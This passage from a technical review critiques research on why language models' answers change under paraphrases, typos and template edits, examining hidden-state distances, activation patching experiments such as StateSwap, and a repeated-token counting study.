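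Within each series, models with a higher average bound also had higher sensitivity scores. This agrees with the theory, but each series has only two or three sizes, so anything else that changes with size could produce the same pattern. A stronger test would check whether, within one model, the questions with the highest bounds are the ones whose answers change.

### Do language models push paraphrases apart?

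The claim that language models disperse paraphrases is based on a comparison with an image classifier. Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The network's representations of images from the same category moved closer together through the first three of its four stages, then apart again in the last. Versions of the network with tighter clusters in the third stage also classified images better. In the language models, the distance between versions of a question mostly grew from layer to layer, though it dropped suddenly at some layers of GPT-2 and Pythia.

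But the two sets of distances are on different scales. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring the distances, so no two vectors could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 in Llama 3.2 3B must have been measured without that scaling, and unscaled distances grow with depth because hidden states get longer. For example, two states of length 1 with an angle of 60° between them are 1 apart. If they grow to length 200 while the angle shrinks to 20°, they are about 70 apart, although their cosine similarity has risen from 0.5 to 0.94.

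Vector length affects the product of gradient and distance less than it affects distance alone. Most current models rescale the last hidden state before computing logits, so doubling its length doesn't change the output. When both hidden states double in length, the distance between them doubles, the gradient halves and the product stays the same. Longer vectors alone therefore explain the rise in the bound less easily than the rise in distance, though the layers in between make this less certain.

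The comparison also lacks a baseline of unrelated questions. If the distance between unrelated questions grows from 1 to 200 while the distance between paraphrases grows only to 70, the paraphrases are becoming closer in relative terms. Paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 did become more alike towards the central layers when similarity was measured by neighbour rank.

Another reason to expect some separation is that the 12 templates don't all call for the same next token, whereas the classifier has to give the same output for every picture of a cat. Four templates end with "Answer:", three end with an instruction to reply A, B, C or D, and five stop after the text of the last option. A letter is a natural continuation after "Answer:", but a line break may be more likely after the last option, even if the model would go on to give the right answer. A model that merged all 12 last-token states would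 therefore be worse at predicting text.

Hua and colleagues raised this objection to scoring answers by the probability of a letter, and it probably explains another of the findings. Liu and Chu used an analysis of variance to split the variation in logits between the template and the question. In every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2, the template accounted for significantly more of the variation than the question did. If some templates prompt the model to answer with a letter and others don't, the template should have a large effect on the letter's logit whatever the question is, though Liu and Chu call the result counterintuitive.

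### Typos, formatting edits and paraphrases

Liu and Chu made one, two or three changes to the body of each prompt to find out which edits move hidden states most. The typos inserted, dropped, swapped or replaced letters, using neighbouring keys. The formatting edits doubled a space, removed a space after a full stop, changed the case of a letter or added a punctuation mark. GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases by replacing one, two or three words with equivalents.

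In most of the 11 models and five datasets, typos produced the largest distances, followed by formatting edits and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest that this is because typos break up tokens the most, while paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged. That is plausible, but the paraphrases were very light. Replacing two words and keeping the sentence structure changes a sentence much less than the loose rewordings that Acevedo and colleagues used. The ranking therefore doesn't show that typos generally disturb hidden states more than paraphrases do.

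The result also ranks the edits by distance. Liu and Chu infer that typos are more likely to change the output, but that inference relies on the bound and therefore on the missing cosine. Comparing the actual log probabilities after each kind of edit would have tested the inference directly.

Four further edits changed the template. Two replaced a single word, such as "helpful" with "useful", one in the first half of the template and the other in the second. The other two shifted tokens to new positions. The slight shift added a word such as "now" near the end, and the heavy shift moved the whole answering instruction to the front. Heavy shifts produced larger distances than slight ones in every model.

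The reported results conflict on whether replacing words or shifting tokens moves hidden states more. The main text reports that shifting tokens moved them more, based on Qwen1.5-4B. The appendix reports the reverse "in all cases", but also states that all the results agree with the main text. This comparison therefore can't support a conclusion either way.

The position of a replaced word also affected how far the state moved, though not consistently. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, replacements in the second half of the template had the larger effect. In Llama 3.2 3B the two halves were about equal, and in Qwen1.5-4B the first half had the larger effect. Pythia and GPT-2 didn't show this shift with model size.

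### Overwriting one state with another

We can't tell from measurements whether the distance comes before the change in output or results from it. In the late layers, the last token's state already contains much of the model's prediction, so two prompts with different predictions will have different states for that reason alone. The same problem applies to the distances Yu and colleagues measured with the answers attached.

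State swapping, which most researchers call activation patching, instead changes a hidden state and measures the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which this report calls the donor and the recipient. The researcher runs the donor and stores its hidden state at one layer and position. While the model processes the recipient, the researcher replaces the state at the same layer and position with the stored one and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the stored state was enough to cause that change in the recipient's context.

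Liu and Chu swapped hidden states between two versions of the same question, which reduced the distance at that layer to zero. They then measured how much the correct option's log probability still differed between the altered run and the normal run that supplied the state. The table gives the average gaps for Qwen1.5-4B on the science questions and the corresponding probability ratios.

| Where the swap took place | Gap in nats | Ratio of probabilities | Reduction |
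|---|---|---|---|
| no swap | 2.49 | 12.1 | – |
| one quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 | 33% |
| halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 | 57% |
| three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 | 71% |

Every swap reduced the gap in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice tests, and later swaps reduced it more. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that distance helps cause prompt sensitivity.

However, much of the result follows from how the experiment works. The next token depends only on the last position's final state, so replacing that state with the donor's would make the two outputs identical and the gap 0. The gap would be 0 for any donor, even an unrelated question, however far apart the two states had been.

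Swapping at an earlier layer leaves a gap because only one position changes. The later layers still attend to the recipient's other tokens, which reintroduces the difference between the prompts. A later swap leaves fewer layers in which this can happen. Swapping every position would have left no gap, because the later layers would have received the donor's whole input. The remaining 0.73 nats also shows a weakness in the original formula, which treats the output as a function of one vector even though it also depends on the states at other positions.

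If each quarter of the network added an equal share of the final gap, swaps at the three depths would leave 1.87, 1.25 and 0.62 nats, fairly close to the measured 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. This model doesn't depend on the distance between hidden states. It assumes only that information from the prompt reaches the last position gradually.

Other swapping experiments support that assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used pairs such as "the linguist will see the student" followed by "the student will be seen by the", where the model has to supply "linguist". Swapping hidden states changed the answer at the subject's position in early layers and at the final token in late layers. By the late layers, the model had evidently moved the relevant information to the final token, where it makes its prediction, so a late swap there replaces more of what determines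 the answer.

### Donors that would separate distance from content

A swap changes everything about the state at once, including its content and its direction and distance from the old state. To test whether distance itself matters, an experiment has to vary distance and keep the rest fixed.

The simplest control would use a donor at the same distance from h₀ in a random direction. If h₀ and h₁ are 70 apart, one would add a random vector of length 70 to h₀ and measure how far the output moves. If the output hardly changed, direction would matter far more than distance. A second control would take the donor from a different question in the same template. If that swap pulled the output towards the other question's answer just as strongly, the original result would show only that the last state carries the answer, which is already accepted.

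A more precise test would split the difference between the hidden states into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. In the example with a distance of 70 and a cosine of 0.01, the part along the gradient has a length of 0.7. Removing it leaves the states 69.997 apart but, to first order, closes the whole gap in log probability. Removing the other part leaves the states only 0.7 apart but doesn't change the gap. If distance were the cause, the second change should close much more of the gap than the first.

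An experiment on logic puzzles comes close to the first of these controls. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, put a short sequence of vectors in front of prompts that asked whether an argument was valid or whether a set of statements could all be true. The vectors were trained to reverse the model's correct answers. Chen compared them with random vectors of the same norm, using puzzles with logical forms that weren't included in the training.

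In Gemma 4 31B, the trained vectors turned 54% to 56% of correct "valid" judgments into "invalid" when the wording or the prompt changed. Random vectors of the same norm did so less than 1% of the time. Across Gemma and a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, the trained vectors had a larger effect than the random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points. So the size of a change at the input predicts its effect very poorly. The trained vectors mostly made the model favor one answer broadly, rather than altering its logic. This is indirect evidence about paraphrases, because no ordinary text corresponds to such vectors, and equal norms at the input don't guarantee equal distances in later layers.

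Changing the recipient prompt is another useful control. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be present. They overwrote the final token's state in the original question with the state from a donor prompt, which was the same question with the requirement spelled out. They did the same to a version of the question where the requirement no longer applied. If the swap merely imposed the donor's answer, it should have badly disrupted this second version.

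In Qwen3-14B, the swap moved the original question 6.4 nats towards the right answer and the control question only 0.84 nats away from it. This is better evidence of a specific effect than a reduced gap alone. In GPT-OSS-20B, the swap barely moved the original question (−0.07 nats), although a linear probe predicted from the hidden state, with 88% accuracy, whether the requirement applied. Li and colleagues conclude that this model represents the requirement but doesn't use it. Judging that conclusion requires the donor's own score, because a swap can't transfer an advantage that the donor lacks.

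Researchers can also compare layers instead of donors. In a test described in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), they identify the five layers where an added instruction changes the hidden states most and the five where it changes them least. They then restore the states from a run without the instruction in one group or the other. If distance matters, restoring the most altered layers should change the output more. But those layers may also be the latest ones, where swaps have a larger effect anyway.

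### Swapping between "correct" and "wrong"

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran swaps with a fuller set of controls. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with two instructions that differed by one word, asking for either the correct options or the wrong ones. Each prompt ended with a token that the model had never seen in training. Padding put this token at the same position in both prompts so that its state could be swapped between them.

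The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B. In both, the states at the added token were hardest to tell apart in the early layers and easiest in the middle ones. Gao and colleagues used 50 training questions to choose a range of layers where the two instructions separated well, 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. They then swapped the token's state at every layer in that range and had the model generate its reasoning and answer. They tested this on 4,607 questions from 17 MMLU subjects and 1,015 Chinese medical questions.

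| Model and test | Accuracy when asked for correct options | Accuracy when asked for wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.52 → 66.53 | 65.38 → 66.31 | 75.46 → 76.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 77.12 → 80.26 | 74.36 → 77.45 | 78.10 → 81.58 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.47 → 69.21 | 68.74 → 72.36 | 72.96 → 78.21 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.91 → 76.82 | 73.54 → 77.92 | 78.67 → 82.48 |

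All values are percentages, measured before and after the swap. The overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both instructions, divided by the number it got right under at least one. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

The gains are modest, and their cause is unclear. All eight accuracies after swapping were above both of the original ones, whereas they should have moved towards the donor's level if a swap passed on the donor's answer. Combining two views of a question might help as voting does. On the medical questions, a plain vote over four unaltered runs, two with each instruction, reached 80.20% in Qwen and 78.90% in GLM. A vote over four swapped runs reached 81.56% and 79.49%. Swapping therefore beat plain voting by about 14 questions in Qwen and six in GLM.

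The scoring rule may also contribute. Each accuracy in the table combines two runs with differently worded instructions, and a question counts as correct only if the model is right both times. For example, a model might be right on 80% of questions with each wording but on only 75% with both. If a swap raised the 75% to 78%, the score would improve by three points even if accuracy with each wording stayed at 80%.

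Gao and colleagues also tested other replacements and measured how similar each new response was to the unaltered one, where 1 means no change. The median similarity was 0.88 with the matched donor, 0.66 when they set the state to zero and 0.62 with a random state from the same layer. Swapping the state of the prompt's last ordinary token hardly changed the response (0.98). Adding the new token without a swap had almost no effect on accuracy, and moving it before the options made more than 95% of swapped responses incoherent or unusable.

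These controls show that the content of the donor state matters, since a state from the same question disturbed the response less than a random one. They don't isolate the effect of distance, because a random state is probably also farther from the state it replaces. They also measure text similarity, so they can't show whether the accuracy gains require a matched donor.

The overlap doesn't show that distance changes the output either. The swap exchanges the two runs' states at the added token within the chosen layers, so the runs are exactly as far apart there as before. Agreement between them still rose, and a smaller distance at that point can't explain the increase.

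In Qwen, separation was strongest around layers 13 to 15, but swaps there changed the output probabilities least, with an average KL divergence of 1.00. Swaps in layers 3 to 5, where the two instructions were hard to tell apart, averaged 1.63, about the same as swaps in layers 25 to 28 (1.64). This pattern also differs from the steady increase with depth that Liu and Chu found. Separation compares the average difference with the spread, so it isn't the same as distance, but these figures don't fit a simple account in which larger differences produce larger effects.

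One prompt in *StateSwap* asks for the one right option out of four, and the other asks for the three wrong ones. Gao and colleagues describe the prompts as semantically equivalent, and the two answers do give the same information. But a correct reply to one prompt is a wrong reply to the other, so the second is more like a lexical distractor than a paraphrase. A model should separate the two to follow the instruction. *StateSwap* is therefore informative about swapping as a method but gives little evidence about whether the hidden states of real paraphrases diverge.

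### The same digit inside, different answers

A counting study that uses true paraphrases shows that a partial match between hidden states guarantees little about the output. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The answer depended on the phrasing, so Venkatesh tried five versions of the instruction and used the logit lens to read the most probable digit or number before and after layer 26, near the end of the network.

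| Instruction | Number before layer 26 | Number after layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times …" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word …" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally the occurrences …" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| the list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Count 'apple' in …" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For both of the first two phrasings, the hidden state at layer 26 contained the correct number, but the model answered only one correctly. For the last three, the state contained an 8, but the model answered 10 to one of them. So the model can give different answers to two paraphrases even when the most important information a researcher can read from their hidden states is the same.

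In the first phrasing, the feed-forward block of layer 26 replaced the 10 with a 14. Separate linear probes could recover the true count from the hidden states at every layer after the embeddings, including layer 26, with R² values above 0.9 (1 would be perfect). Venkatesh argues that the model represents the count correctly but fails to pass it on to the output. Removing the block's contribution moved the logits towards the right answer, but the model still output 14. Replacing the contribution with an average from lists of different words produced 11. The block therefore contributes to the error but can't be its only source.

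The most probable number is also a coarse summary of a vector with thousands of coordinates. The same block raised the logit of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75 under the first phrasing and by 1.06 under the second. If 10 had been ahead by 1.4 logits in both cases, the first increase would have put 14 ahead and the second wouldn't have, which would be enough to explain both results at that layer. Venkatesh didn't measure the distance between the states, so they may also have differed in many other ways.

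Separators had a stronger effect than most of the phrasings. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars replaced the spaces between the apples, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly every time, and the block in layer 26 shifted the output towards 10 instead of 14. With commas, the block's contribution changed from +1.75 to −4.13. None of the separators tested helped Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The paraphrase results come from one model and a single prompt per phrasing, so they provide a counterexample but don't show how often this happens. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a way to study the issue more broadly. It scores each attention head on how much the head's output changes the answer when researchers transplant it into another run, and separately on how similarly the head represents a concept across formats. For the counting prompts, an obvious next step would be to take the state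 that enters layer 26 under "How many times" and put it into the run that begins "Count the number of times". If the answer changed from 14 to 10, the cause would be something in that state that the decoded number doesn't capture.
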